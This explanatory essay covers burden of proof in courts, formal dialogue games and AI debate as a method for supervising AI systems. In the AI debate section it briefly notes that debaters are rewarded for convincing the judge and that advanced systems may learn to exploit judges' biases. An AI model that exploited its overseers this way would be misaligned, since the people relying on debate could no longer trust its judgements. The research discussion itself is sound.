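# Burden of proof in formal dialogue games and in AI debate

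## What a burden of proof is, and what AI debate is

A party has the burden of proof (or onus) on a point if that party loses the point when the arguments on it are not good enough. Courts assign the burden by law. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to assign it through the rules of formal dialogue games, which specify what moves two arguers may make, when, and with what effect. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied a related game, AI debate, as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. In all these settings, the arguments can end without settling the question, so there must be a rule for who loses when that happens.

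In the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the winner changed when the burden of proof moved from one side to the other. Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, was entitled under federal law to an individual education plan. His parents thought the plan from their Maryland school district was inadequate, enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. After a hearing, an administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden, and ruled for the district. A federal court then put the burden on the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence truly in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents, although the judge's view of the evidence had barely changed.

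The Supreme Court put the burden of proof back on the parents. Its main reason was that whoever asks a court to change the present state of affairs should justify the request. The Court considered the parents' best argument to be that schools know more about their own plans, and that fairness is a reason not to make people prove facts that only their opponent knows. It replied that the statute already gave parents access to the records and a right to an independent evaluation.

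The burden of proof is distinct from the standard of proof, which is how strong a case must be to meet the burden. Prakken and Sartor (2009) explain in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* that civil courts ordinarily require the balance of probabilities and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under the civil standard, the Schaffers, who had the burden, would lose if the evidence were evenly balanced and win if it tipped slightly their way. They would still lose on that slightly favorable evidence if the criminal standard applied.

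A presumption is a claim that the parties must treat as true until someone gives enough reason against it. The Schaffers were in effect asking the Court to presume every education plan invalid until the district showed otherwise, and the Court declined. Presumptions are closely tied to burdens, although a burden falls on a party rather than a claim. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) says that calling a claim a presumption indicates that anyone who would reject it bears the burden. The claim need not be probable. Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century archbishop from whom most modern accounts start, expressly denied that a presumption means "a preponderance of probability in its favour". He meant that the claim is already in place and stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. Much of the argument over dialogue games is about whether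 he was right to leave probability out.

Last, the default is the outcome a procedure returns when the argument has settled nothing. Because the Schaffers had the burden, the default was that the district did not pay. (The Court used the phrase "default rule" differently, for the usual practice of placing the burden on the plaintiff.) In court, assigning the burden also sets the default. Lord Hoffmann, in *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 British care case, described the law as a binary system in which the court treats a fact as not having happened if the party with the burden fails to prove it. Other procedures could set a default without giving either side a burden, for example by having an umpire declare a draw whenever the arguments are level.

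Legislators and officials can also choose the default. The US Department of Labor used to apply a "true doubt" rule to certain benefits claims, including those of miners with black lung disease. Under this rule, the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1994 because a federal statute required the opposite result.

Evidence is seldom exactly level, and the Supreme Court remarked that it would be in very few cases like the Schaffers'. But the burden also decides cases in which the evidence is poor. In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)*, which reached the House of Lords in 1985, a ship had sunk in calm seas after water burst into her engine room. Her owners, claiming on their insurance, blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought the submarine extremely improbable and the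 rival explanation no better, perhaps virtually impossible, so he accepted the submarine. The Lords reversed him. Lord Brandon wrote that a judge in that position need not choose between two bad theories. He can say that the cause remains in doubt, in which case the owners lose, because the burden is theirs and the insurers have no duty to prove anything. Asking which of two stories is more plausible can therefore produce a different winner from asking whether one party has met its burden.

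### Three burdens in one trial

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for several things. In *Schaffer* the Court meant the burden of persuasion, which specifies who must prove a statement to the required standard or lose on it. A court checks this burden once, after all the evidence is in. The burden of production specifies who must bring evidence on an issue at a given stage. If that party fails, the judge immediately rules against it on the issue, but the party only needs enough evidence for reasonable people to disagree. The tactical burden is a party's own estimate that it would lose if it now said nothing more. Unlike the other two, this burden does not come from any law.

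Prakken and Sartor work through a murder trial in which all three burdens appear. The prosecution has the burdens of production and persuasion for the claims that the accused killed the victim and that he intended to. Suppose it proves both. The court would convict if the trial stopped here, so the tactical burden is now on the defence.

The defence wants to argue self-defence, and it has the burden of production on that issue because the prosecution cannot anticipate every excuse. It calls a witness who says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. If the judge finds this evidence too weak for reasonable people to disagree about the issue, self-defence is out of the case. Otherwise, the defence has met its burden of production, which plays no further part and does not pass to the prosecution. The prosecution has the burden of persuasion, which in a criminal case covers the absence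 of self-defence as well as the killing and the intent. It now also has the tactical burden, because an acquittal has become likely. So it calls a second witness, who says that the accused had time to run away. If that would probably convince the court, the tactical burden returns to the defence, which might reply that the second witness is a friend of the victim and therefore unreliable. The tactical burden can keep shifting for as long as either side has something to add.

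Only the tactical burden moved here. In Prakken and Sartor's view, lawyers who speak of the burden of production "shifting" have confused it with the tactical burden.

Although the burden of persuasion on each issue is fixed, different parties can carry it on different issues. In a civil case over a contract, the plaintiff must prove offer and acceptance, but a defendant who pleads that she was insane when she accepted must prove it. If the evidence on her sanity is evenly balanced, she loses that issue. In the murder trial, by contrast, the accused goes free if the evidence on self-defence is evenly balanced. Godden and Walton draw a related distinction between a local burden, which applies to a particular claim, and a global burden, which applies to a party's case as a whole.

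Prakken and Sartor's system also gives the burden of persuasion an exact logical form. At any stage of a dispute, every argument has one of three statuses. It is justified if it survives all attacks, whether by itself or because other arguments defeat its attackers. It is overruled if a justified argument attacks it, and defensible if it belongs to an unresolved conflict. A party that bears the burden of persuasion for a claim must finish with a justified argument for it. A merely defensible argument is not enough, so that party loses every unresolved conflict on the claim. When two arguments conflict, the stronger one defeats the weaker outright only if it is stronger by the margin that the standard of proof requires. Otherwise each defeats the other and the conflict stays unresolved. The tactical burden is therefore heavier for the prosecution, which has to remove doubt, than for the defence,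 which only has to raise it.

### The parts of a dialogue game

Courts have rules for who bears which burden of proof, but people arguing over dinner do not. Alfred Sidgwick, a Victorian logician whom Godden and Walton discuss, thought this ruled out any general theory modelled on the law, because nobody outside special institutions has the authority to make such rules. He wrote in 1884 that if someone misplaces the burden, the only penalty is that the assertion goes untested and the audience stays unconvinced. A dialogue game avoids this problem by setting rules that players accept when they agree to play.

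The modern study of games of this kind probably began with Charles Hamblin's work of 1970 and 1971. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews them and illustrates them with a short dispute. Paul claims that his car is safe. The claim enters his commitment store, the running list of statements that a player has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. Olga asks why. Her question is a challenge, a move that asks for an argument without asserting that the claim is false, and it leaves both stores unchanged. Paul answers that the car has an airbag, which adds the airbag to his store. Olga concedes the airbag, which adds it to hers, but claims that the car is not safe. Paul can now challenge her. She cites newspaper reports of airbags that expand without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers carry such reports but replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters.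 Olga does not answer this and argues instead that the car is unsafe because its top speed is high. Paul withdraws his claim, which removes it from his store, and Olga wins.

The quarrel has most of the parts of a dialogue game. Such a game has two players, one who defends the claim and one who doubts it, and a short list of permitted moves: claim, challenge, argue, concede and withdraw. Commitment rules determine what each move adds to or removes from a player's store of commitments. Reply rules, which Prakken calls the protocol, determine whose turn it is and which moves are allowed at each point. An ending rule determines when the game is over, and an outcome rule determines who has won. Players judge for themselves which of the permitted moves are wise.

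Two features matter for the burden of proof. First, commitments are public positions and need not match beliefs, so an accused man who knows he is guilty can be committed to his innocence. Second, the available moves depend only on the dialogue so far and a fixed stock of undisputed background knowledge, such as the relevant statutes in a legal dispute. They do not depend on how credible Paul's claim was before he made it. In Prakken's notation, the protocol is a function *P* that takes the dialogue so far, *d*, and returns the set *P*(*d*) of available moves. The dialogue ends when that set is empty.

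### AI debate

Developers often train AI systems on human judgements of what the systems do, but this fails when a task is too complicated for a person to judge. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system help. A person may be unable to find a subtle flaw in an answer but able to recognise it once an equally able opponent points it out. In their zero-sum game, two systems receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which system wins. Asked for the best place to go on vacation, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue along this single line of argument, out of a tree of possible ones, until neither expects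 to change the judge's mind. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true is an empirical question. The wider problem is now called scalable oversight, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists debate among the primary approaches to it.

In the 2018 version, the AI systems choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) the experimenters assign each debater an answer to defend. The judge is still weaker than the debaters, and the side the judge believes still wins. Training therefore rewards whatever convinces the judge, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Judges also start with beliefs and biases, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments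 Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced systems may learn to exploit them. The original rules also have no default loser for when the judge cannot tell who is right. The judge has to pick a side anyway, as the trial judge in the *Popi M* case wrongly believed he had to.

Dialogue-game rules suit such a judge because anyone can apply them from the transcript without knowing the subject, but they may give the wrong answer. Suppose Paul had claimed only that his car has wheels. Olga may challenge that too, and the protocol allows him the same replies as if he had claimed that his car can fly. Most people would say that Paul should argue for the flying car, and that if anyone should argue about the wheels, it is Olga. It is therefore unclear whether rules that depend only on who said what, and when, can place the burden correctly. If they cannot, placing it also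 requires an estimate of how plausible the claims are. In AI debate the obvious source of that estimate is the judge, but the debate is held because the judge's unaided opinion is not good enough.

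## Dialogue rules that assign the burden by the order of challenges

Most dialogue games assign the burden of proof through some version of the challenge rule, which requires a player who asserts a claim to support it or withdraw it when challenged. Under this rule, Paul has the burden of proof because he said that his car was safe and Olga then asked why. The games differ, however, in what counts as an answer to "Why?" and which claims a player may challenge, and these differences can change who has to argue.

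### Hamblin's Why-Because system

Charles Hamblin wanted to find out how fallacies such as begging the question arise in conversation. For this purpose he described a simple game, the Why-Because system with questions, in *Fallacies* (1970). Two players, White and Black, take turns, with White moving first, and both can see both commitment stores. They have five kinds of move:

- "Assertion A" puts A forward as a claim and adds it to the speaker's store.
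- "No commitment A" withdraws A. A speaker who never held A can also use this move to make that clear.
- "Question A, B, ..." asks the hearer which of the listed statements are true.
- "Why A?" asks the hearer for an argument with A as its conclusion.
- "Resolve A" asks a hearer who is committed to both A and not-A to clear up the contradiction. Hamblin needed this move to model Socratic discussions, in which the questioner leads the other person into inconsistency.

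Van Laar points out that, for Hamblin, the rules about replies give each kind of move its meaning. For example, after the question "P or Q?", the hearer may assert P, assert Q, deny that either is true, or decline to be committed to "P or Q". How much the hearer must do in response to "Why A?" likewise depends on the replies that the rules permit.

Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, gives a simplified version of Hamblin's rule, under which the hearer of "Why A?" may assert A, disclaim A, or state some B together with "if B then A". So if Olga asks Paul why his car is safe, he may say that it is safe, that he is not committed to its being safe, or that it has an airbag and a car with an airbag is safe. Only the last reply is an argument. If Paul had a duty to prove his claim, he would have to argue for it or withdraw it, but under this rule he can also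 repeat it each time Olga asks, without ever giving an argument.

The extra replies are useful because Hamblin's basic rules let a player ask "Why A?" about something the other player never said. If Olga asks Paul why his car is fast, he needs a way to tell her whether he thinks it is. The extra replies cause trouble only when he has already claimed that it is. Walton is inconsistent about this case, because elsewhere in the same paper he writes that a challenged player in Hamblin's system must prove the assertion at the next move or give it up. That would be true only if a player who had already asserted A could not answer by repeating the assertion.

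Hamblin considered two further rules without making either compulsory. One would let a player ask "Why A?" only if the hearer is committed to A and the asker is not. Olga could not ask why the car is fast until Paul had said that it was, and she could not ask why it has an airbag after conceding that it has one. A challenged player would already be committed to the claim, so the rules would not need to allow asserting it again as a reply. Without that reply, Hamblin's rule would require the player to argue for the claim or withdraw it.

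The other optional rule would require both players to be already committed to the reasons given in an answer. Before Paul could cite the airbag, Olga would have to grant both that the car has one and that a car with an airbag is safe. The rule makes some sense if Paul is trying to persuade her, since an argument from premises she rejects gives her no reason to change her mind. Hamblin still thought it "unnecessarily strong". If the players adopted both optional rules, Olga could not challenge Paul's reasons without first withdrawing her own commitment to them.

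Hamblin did not call this a burden of proof. According to Walton, he replaced that concept with the simpler one of "initiative", which is something like having the upper hand as the argument moves back and forth. Walton supposes that Hamblin found burden of proof too complex for a single chapter. ICAR's *Burden of Proof*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, instead identifies the player with the initiative as the one who makes the first move, and places the burden on that player. Walton's interpretation fits the game better, because both players can issue challenges and the duty to reply can pass between them many times after the first move.

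Hamblin's game also has no burden of proof in the full sense, because nobody can lose. Wells and Reed (2012), in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, translated a range of dialogue games into a form that computers can process, and found that Hamblin's has no rules for ending or winning. Its rules determine who must reply next but don't penalize a poor reply.

### Stricter versions of the rule

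The logician Jim Mackenzie published the game DC in 1979. It has the same five kinds of move as Hamblin's game, but it does not let a player answer a challenge by repeating the challenged statement. A player who hears "Why P?" must withdraw P, give a reason that is not itself under challenge, or demand that the challenger acknowledge commitments that already imply P. Because P is under challenge, the player also cannot defend P with Q and then, on hearing "Why Q?", defend Q with P. *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (Moore and Hobbes, 1996) adopted a slightly amended version of DC for a computer program meant to debate with students.

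In DC, silence also counts as agreement, since a statement by either player enters both players' stores. The hearer can get out of the commitment by challenging the statement. The opening of Paul and Olga's quarrel would change their stores as follows.

| Move | Paul's store afterwards | Olga's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paul claims that his car is safe | safe | safe |
| Olga asks why it is safe | safe | why safe? |
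| Paul answers that it has an airbag | safe; airbag; if airbag, then safe | why safe?; airbag; if airbag, then safe |

In the usual commitment rules that Prakken lists, Olga's challenge would leave both stores unchanged. In DC, it removes "safe" from her store and adds a record of the challenge. Paul's answer then commits her to two statements that together imply that the car is safe. If she asks again why it is safe, Paul can point this out, and she must accept the conclusion or give up one of the two statements. To continue the argument, she should challenge the claim about the airbag or its connection with safety.

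A challenge in DC also adds the challenged statement to the hearer's store if it is not already there. If Olga asked Paul why the car is fast before he had mentioned its speed, he would be committed to the statement that the car is fast until he withdrew it. Hamblin's optional restriction on challenges would prevent this question.

Walton and Erik Krabbe stated the duty to argue more directly in their 1995 game for permissive persuasion dialogue, or PPD. Under rule 8a, a player whose assertion the other challenges must present "in the next move, at least one argument for that assertion". In the basic version, PPD0, which Wells and Reed translated, the player may retract the assertion instead. PPD0 records assertions and concessions separately, and players have to defend only their assertions. For example, Paul cannot make Olga prove that the car has an airbag if she has only conceded it.

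The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst have a similar rule for what they call a critical discussion, in which a party who advances a standpoint must defend it if the other party asks. Walton warns that this rule may differ from rule 8a. A standpoint is a position on the question that the parties agreed at the start to discuss, so the duty to defend it lasts for the whole discussion, and Walton therefore treats it as a global burden. Rule 8a creates only a local burden, which applies to anything a player asserts during the dialogue and which the player can meet with a single argument.

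Arno Lodder used the challenge rule in DiaLaw, a game for legal arguments that he implemented as a computer program. *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure* (Leenes, 2001) lists the game's four moves as claim, accept, question and withdraw. A player who questions a claim obliges the other to justify or withdraw it. The claim must come from the other player's immediately preceding move. A player may question a claim even while committed to it, which Hamblin's optional restriction would forbid.

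DiaLaw also makes players accept the consequences of their commitments. In one of Lodder's examples, Bert claims that a man is a murderer, Ernie questions this, and Bert replies that the man shot his former wife. Ernie accepts the reply, and because he is also committed to the rule that anyone who shoots a person is a murderer, he has to accept Bert's original claim, and Bert wins. The game ends only when both players are committed to the original claim or the player who made it withdraws it, so it never ends if neither player gives way.

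### The stolen rake

Walton tests his ideas about burden of proof on a short argument over a garden rake. Alfred has alleged that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and Dana claims that Bob did not. This is a mixed dispute, since each asserts the negation of the other's claim. Neither has to give an argument at the outset because neither has challenged the other. Applying rule 8a to the seven moves, and letting players withdraw a claim instead of defending it, gives the following result.

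| Move | Who owes an argument afterwards | Reason under rule 8a |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana asks why anyone should think that Bob stole Kathy's rake | Alfred | Dana has challenged Alfred's allegation |
| 2. Alfred answers that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard | Nobody | Alfred has given an argument |
| 3. Dana asks why anyone should think that Bob took it from the yard | Alfred | Dana has challenged what Alfred asserted at move 2 |
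| 4. Alfred answers that Mary saw Bob take it | Nobody | Alfred has given an argument |
| 5. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past | Nobody | Dana has made an assertion, and Alfred has not challenged it |
| **6. Alfred asks why anyone should think that Bob did not steal the rake** | **Dana** | **Alfred has challenged what Dana claimed at the outset** |
| 7. Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale showing that he bought the rake | Nobody | Dana has given an argument |

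The other games would treat some of these moves differently. If Alfred had been allowed the three replies that Walton attributes to Hamblin, he could have answered the challenges at moves 1 and 3 by repeating himself. DC would have required him to give a reason or withdraw, unless Dana's commitments already implied the claim.

Up to move 4, Alfred seems to be winning, although his case is weak. For instance, Bob might have borrowed the rake with Kathy's permission. After move 5 the case is weaker, because the only witness has a record of lying. Alfred now has a tactical burden, since he is likely to lose the argument if he says nothing. However, rule 8a does not oblige him to answer an objection. He could reply that an old lie is a poor reason to think that Mary is lying this time, or challenge Dana to show that Mary ever lied.

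At move 6, Alfred instead answers Dana's objection with a challenge of his own. Walton notes that some would call this an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a claim as true because nobody has disproved it. But Dana claimed that Bob had not stolen the rake, so rule 8a allows the challenge. The duty to argue passes to Dana, even though Alfred has not repaired his own case.

Hamblin's game would also permit move 6, even with the optional restriction on challenges, because Dana is committed to Bob's innocence and Alfred is not. DC would permit it too, because a player may follow a plain statement with any kind of move. DiaLaw would forbid it, but only because Dana's preceding claim was about Mary. If that claim had been that Bob was innocent, Alfred could have questioned it.

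Dana could have avoided the problem by merely doubting that Bob stole the rake, without asserting his innocence. Alfred would then have had nothing to challenge under rule 8a. In Hamblin's basic game or in DC, Alfred could still ask for an argument, but Dana could reply "no commitment".

Alfred's move backfires. Nobody can steal their own property, so if the bill of sale is genuine, his allegation is false. Walton concludes that it can be unwise to keep asking an opponent "Why?" in this kind of dialogue. But without the bill or some other argument, Dana would have had to withdraw the claim that Bob was innocent. In PPD0, a player who retracts an initial claim loses the game, so Alfred would have won even though his only evidence was the word of a witness who had lied before.

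### What the challenge rule achieves

The challenge rule lets two players settle who must argue without asking anyone else. In a court, as Leenes notes, allocating the burden is an important part of the judge's work, but many dialogue games have no judge. To decide whether Alfred must give an argument at move 3, the players only need to check whether he asserted that Bob took the rake and whether Dana has challenged that assertion, and they don't have to agree on how likely it is that Bob took it.

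A computer can make the same check. Moore and Hobbes chose DC partly because its rules allow at most three kinds of reply to a question, a challenge or a demand to resolve a contradiction, which makes it easier for a program to decide whether a reply is legal. The program needs only the moves and the two commitment stores, not the speaker's intentions. Moore and Hobbes add that a machine can take part without anyone having to suppose that it has beliefs, because the stores record commitments.

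There are limits to what a program can check in this way. In Hamblin's game, Alfred could answer move 1 by stating that the moon is round and that if the moon is round, Bob stole the rake. This has the required form, so the program would accept it as an argument. Dana could then challenge the absurd conditional, but the program could not detect the absurdity. For DC, a program must also determine which conclusions follow immediately from a player's commitments. Mackenzie suggested building up a list of inferences that people find it bizarre to doubt. Wells and Reed observe that he left the players to decide which patterns of inference to use, so a program cannot apply this part of the rules until someone has chosen the patterns.

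The rule also discourages people from making claims that they cannot support. Each assertion gives the opponent something new to challenge, and Walton says that the best defence is therefore to make as few commitments as possible. (His own version of the game exempts claims that both players accept from the start as common knowledge.)

In a 2007 paper that Walton discusses, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that each claim needs its own burden of proof. They think failing to support one claim usually has little effect on whether a speaker persuades the other side. Walton accepts that players who want to win may need no further incentive to support the claims on which their case depends. He thinks the burden matters more in a cooperative inquiry, where the parties want to prove something so well that they will not have to reopen the question.

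But a desire to persuade gives people little reason to support a claim that their listeners already believe. If everyone in the neighbourhood already thinks that Bob is a thief, Alfred doesn't need evidence to persuade them. Under the challenge rule, Dana can still make him produce some.

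## How the challenge rule goes wrong, and attempts to repair it

The challenge rule lets Dana demand evidence against an unpopular neighbour, but it also allows endless demands. Suppose Bert claims that trains can go fast. Ernie asks why, and Bert answers that an express overtook his car on the motorway. Ernie asks why anyone should believe that, and Bert says his wife saw it too. Ernie asks why anyone should believe her. Each answer is a new assertion for Ernie to challenge, so Bert can obey the rule at every turn and never finish defending his claim.

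Leenes warns of this regress, and thinks DiaLaw is prone to it because players can question even statements they are committed to. A party without the burden of proof can also use such questions to stall, because the other side needs time and effort to find proof. Stricter games do not help Bert much. In DC he cannot argue in a circle, so unless Ernie's own commitments imply the claim, Bert will eventually run out of reasons and have to withdraw something that nobody doubts.

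DiaLaw also puts the burden of proof on people who contradict a claim instead of questioning it. In Leenes's example, Bert claims that a man is a murderer and Ernie replies that the man is not. If Bert questions this reply, Ernie has to justify it, although Bert has given no evidence for the accusation. Ernie cannot respond by questioning the accusation, because DiaLaw allows questions only about the immediately preceding claim. If Ernie had asked "Is he?" instead of denying the accusation, Bert would have had to argue first.

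In a mixed dispute, the burden therefore depends on who speaks first. Suppose Ernie opens by claiming that the man is not a murderer, Bert replies that he is, and Ernie questions the reply. Bert then has the burden, although the two claims and the evidence are the same as before. PPD's rule 8a does not limit challenges to the preceding claim, but it requires a challenged player to argue in the next move, so the burden falls on whoever is slower to ask "Why?".

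Dana could have avoided the burden of proof over the rake by asserting nothing, and the same tactic can protect someone who has done real harm. Leenes discusses *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case in which Tice and Simonson both fired at a bird while hunting and some of the shot hit their companion Summers in the eye and lip. Under the challenge rule, Summers might claim that Tice shot him. Tice would ask why he thinks so, and Summers, who cannot tell whose gun the shot came from, would have to withdraw. The same would happen if he accused Simonson. Each hunter would escape by asking a question, although at least one of them shot him. The challenge rule places no obligations on a person who only doubts a claim, and the argumentation theorists van Laar and Krabbe ask what obligations, if any, such a person has.

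Finally, a player who has the burden of proof might never lose. Suppose Bert says that a witness saw the man shoot his former wife, Ernie says that the witness is lying, and neither will withdraw anything. Bert has met his obligation to argue, but DiaLaw has no arbiter to decide whether he argued well enough, so the deadlock remains.

### Three games and a Dutch court

Leenes compared DiaLaw and two richer games with the Dutch civil summons procedure, in which the parties exchange written pleadings before a fairly passive court.

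The Toulmin Dialogue Game, by Trevor Bench-Capon, divides an argument into parts that a player can ask for separately. Suppose Alice claims that she and Bob have a valid contract. When Bob asks why, she supplies data, namely that two witnesses heard him accept her offer. He can then ask for the warrant, which is the rule that offer and acceptance make a valid contract. Bob accepts the rule, and a referee asks whether he wants to rebut Alice's claim. He says that he was insane during the negotiations and that insanity makes a contract invalid. In DiaLaw he could have denied that the contract was valid and waited for Alice to question him, but here he must support a rebuttal at once. Alice asks for the backing, meaning the authority behind his argument, and Bob cites a court document that declares him insane. If the players are deadlocked, the referee takes over and can either choose another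 claim for them to discuss or end the game, but cannot decide who must prove what.

Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties find out what they disagree about. Each player must concede or deny every claim the other makes. A player who denies a claim is only asking for support, like a player who questions one in DiaLaw. The other player can deny the denial, which leaves the issue for trial and prevents a regress.

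| Procedure | When a party must support a claim | What happens in a deadlock | Can a party who merely doubts a claim have to disprove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaLaw | When the other player questions it | The game does not end | No |
| Toulmin Dialogue Game | When the other player questions it, or at once if it is a rebuttal | The referee intervenes | No |
| Pleadings Game | When the other player denies it | The players leave the issue for trial | No |
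| Dutch civil procedure | From the outset | The court decides | Yes |

The Dutch code, as Leenes describes it, puts the burden of proof on the party who wants to rely on the legal consequences of a fact, unless a special provision or reasonableness requires otherwise. Someone who sues over a wrongful act must prove the act, the damage and the connection between them, and the defendant must prove any justification. Contradicting the plaintiff does not shift the burden to the defendant. In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a defendant need not prove facts that he raises only to cast doubt on the plaintiff's facts.

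A special provision of the Dutch Civil Code would have helped Summers. He would only have had to show that his injury came from a shot by one or both of the hunters, and each hunter could then escape liability by showing that his shot did not cause it. Reasonableness can also shift the burden. Leenes gives the example of a doctor, who can prove that he acted carefully much more easily than a patient can prove that the doctor did not. In a 1987 case, however, the Supreme Court left the burden on the patient and only required the doctor to support his denial with enough facts to give the patient something to argue from. None of the three games has a rule like this, under which the doctor must say more but still wins if the evidence is even.

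Leenes's main objection is that in all three games a player can have the burden of proof only for a statement that player is committed to. But a Dutch judge may order a defendant who merely challenges the plaintiff's claim *p* to prove that *p* is false. The law also treats well-known facts as true by default, so if Ernie questions whether trains can go fast, he has to prove that they cannot.

This would end Ernie's questions, but someone must decide which facts are well known. The Dutch Supreme Court once held that the danger of yew to horses was not well known, so a man who had left yew trimmings within a horse's reach won his case, although the horse ate them and died. Critics in the press called this a decision by city lawyers, because anyone who gardens knows that yew is poisonous to horses.

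Leenes proposes giving dialogue games a catalogue of the burdens that go with each provision of the Dutch Civil Code. A program could then work out who must prove what in a Dutch lawsuit, but the catalogue would not help people arguing about subjects the code does not cover. His comparison shows that the games cannot reproduce the Dutch allocations, but it does not show that those allocations are right.

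### Deciding who defends first

Players without a judge might try to return a challenge. In a dialogue from Krabbe's *Profiles of Dialogue* (1999), Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks "Why?", and Peter answers "Why not?". Krabbe objects that Peter is attacking a position Olga has not taken, since she has only expressed doubt. If Peter may answer like this, Olga must be free to ask "Why?" again, so they may never settle anything.

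Returning the challenge makes more sense in a mixed dispute, where both sides have made a claim. *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2002) gives a seven-turn procedure that lets each side return the challenge only once. In one of its examples, the owner of a purple vase says that another person dropped it, and that person says he did not.

| Turn | Move |
|---|---|
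| 1 | The owner challenges the guest to show that he did not drop the vase |
| 2 | The guest refuses |
| 3 | The owner asks why he refuses |
| 4 | The guest challenges the owner to show that he did drop it |
| 5 | The owner either starts to defend the accusation or refuses |
| 6 | If the owner refuses, the guest asks why |
| 7 | The owner may not challenge the guest again, but may start a discussion about who should go first |

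The restriction at turn 7 prevents the endless exchange that worried Krabbe. However, the seven turns only establish when the parties may discuss the order of defence, and the parties still need a reason to choose one order over the other. Where an institution such as a criminal court has its own rules, van Eemeren and Houtlosser follow those. Elsewhere they rely on what they call the pragmatic status quo, the shared premises that define the two parties' relationship at that moment. Whoever goes against these premises must defend first. An accuser usually goes against them by asking the other person to see the relationship differently, so the owner of the vase should begin.

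Their other example gives the opposite result. One person says that Jan's train to Warsaw leaves at ten, and the other objects that the trains leave at odd hours. People normally accept plain information like this until they have a reason not to, so the person who objects should defend his objection first. Once he has supported it, the first speaker must defend the claim about ten o'clock. Both people have a duty to defend what they said, but only one of them has what van Eemeren and Houtlosser, borrowing Hamblin's word, call the burden of initiative, the duty to do it now.

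The status quo explains a difference that the challenge rule doesn't capture, since both examples consist of a claim and its denial, with neither side having argued yet. But who speaks first can still affect the result. Suppose the guest had met the owner at the door and said, "Before you ask, I didn't drop your vase." According to van Eemeren and Houtlosser, a speaker who shows that he expects opposition has no presumption in his favour and must argue first if someone opposes him. The guest would therefore have to argue first, although his denial disturbs the relationship less than the owner's accusation would.

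The criterion also depends entirely on what these two people accept, which Van Eemeren and Houtlosser distinguish from warranted belief and from the state of knowledge in a field. If two friends have always agreed that the earth is flat and one of them comes to think it is round, that friend must defend his new view first. This may be a good way to keep a conversation going, but it is less good for finding out what is true.

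The parties may also disagree about which assumptions they share. The owner might say that, after three broken plates, everyone in the house takes it for granted that the guest breaks things. If the guest denies this, they have another mixed dispute and need to know who must defend first in it. The procedure sets who may open the discussion about the order of defence, but it gives neither side a burden of proof within that discussion. It also doesn't settle who loses if the owner and the guest both give poor arguments.

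### Arguing about who should argue

A discussion about who should go first is a metadialogue, a dialogue about a dialogue. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates complains that he is too forgetful to follow long speeches and asks for short answers. Protagoras wants to know which of them will judge the right length. They eventually agree to take turns asking questions, with the audience as umpire.

*Metadialogues* (Krabbe, 2002) proposed rules for moving between a dialogue and a dialogue about it, or metadialogue. Suppose Olga thinks Peter's reply "Why not?" was illegitimate. She may challenge its permissibility, which suspends their conversation about the weather. She must then show that the move breaks the rules, and Peter starts out conceding any rules they have already agreed on. If Olga wins, Peter must take the move back and pay the costs of the metadialogue, but he may try a different move.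 If Peter wins, his move stands, and Olga must pay the costs and return to the weather. The same rules apply if either of them objects to a move in the metadialogue, and at every higher level.

Krabbe's rules therefore give a dispute about the rules its own burden of proof, which always falls on the person who objects. He considers the rules fair because they treat both players alike and balance the right to object against the right to resist objections. But he admits that they do not stop an infinite regress. Having to pay the costs discourages frivolous objections, yet a player who is about to lose a metadialogue can avoid the loss by opening another one about it. His only advice to someone with such an opponent is to abandon the conversation. The alternative is a top level at which nobody may object to anything. Krabbe thinks this may work for machines, but that for humans it "has a ring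 of dogmatism".

Walton (2014), in *Solving the Problems of Burden of Proof*, credits Krabbe with opening a largely unexplored line of research, to which Walton himself had already contributed. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) extends a persuasion game so that the players can argue about the burden of proof during the game. When one player challenges a claim, the other can challenge the challenge. They may then begin a separate dialogue about whether the claim or its negation needs an argument.

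This gives "Why not?" a better meaning. Peter would be saying that Olga ought to have to show that the weather will change, and she could ask him for his reasons. He would no longer be treating her as if she had claimed that it will. Krabbe had already defended something similar in 1999. Suppose Peter and Olga both take for granted that the fine weather is holding. Peter uses this as a reason for putting off their skating trip until tomorrow, and Olga suddenly asks why he believes it. Krabbe thinks Peter may reasonably ask her to justify withdrawing her agreement.

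Prakken and colleagues found that arguments about the burden of proof are often really about the exact form of a rule. In the case of Alice and Bob's contract, one version of the rule is that an offer and its acceptance by people of sound mind make a contract. Soundness of mind is then a condition that Alice must prove. The other version is that offer and acceptance make a contract unless one party was insane, in which case Bob must prove the exception. The two versions lead to different outcomes only when nobody can tell whether Bob was sane, so by arguing over which version is correct, Alice and Bob are also arguing over who loses in that case.

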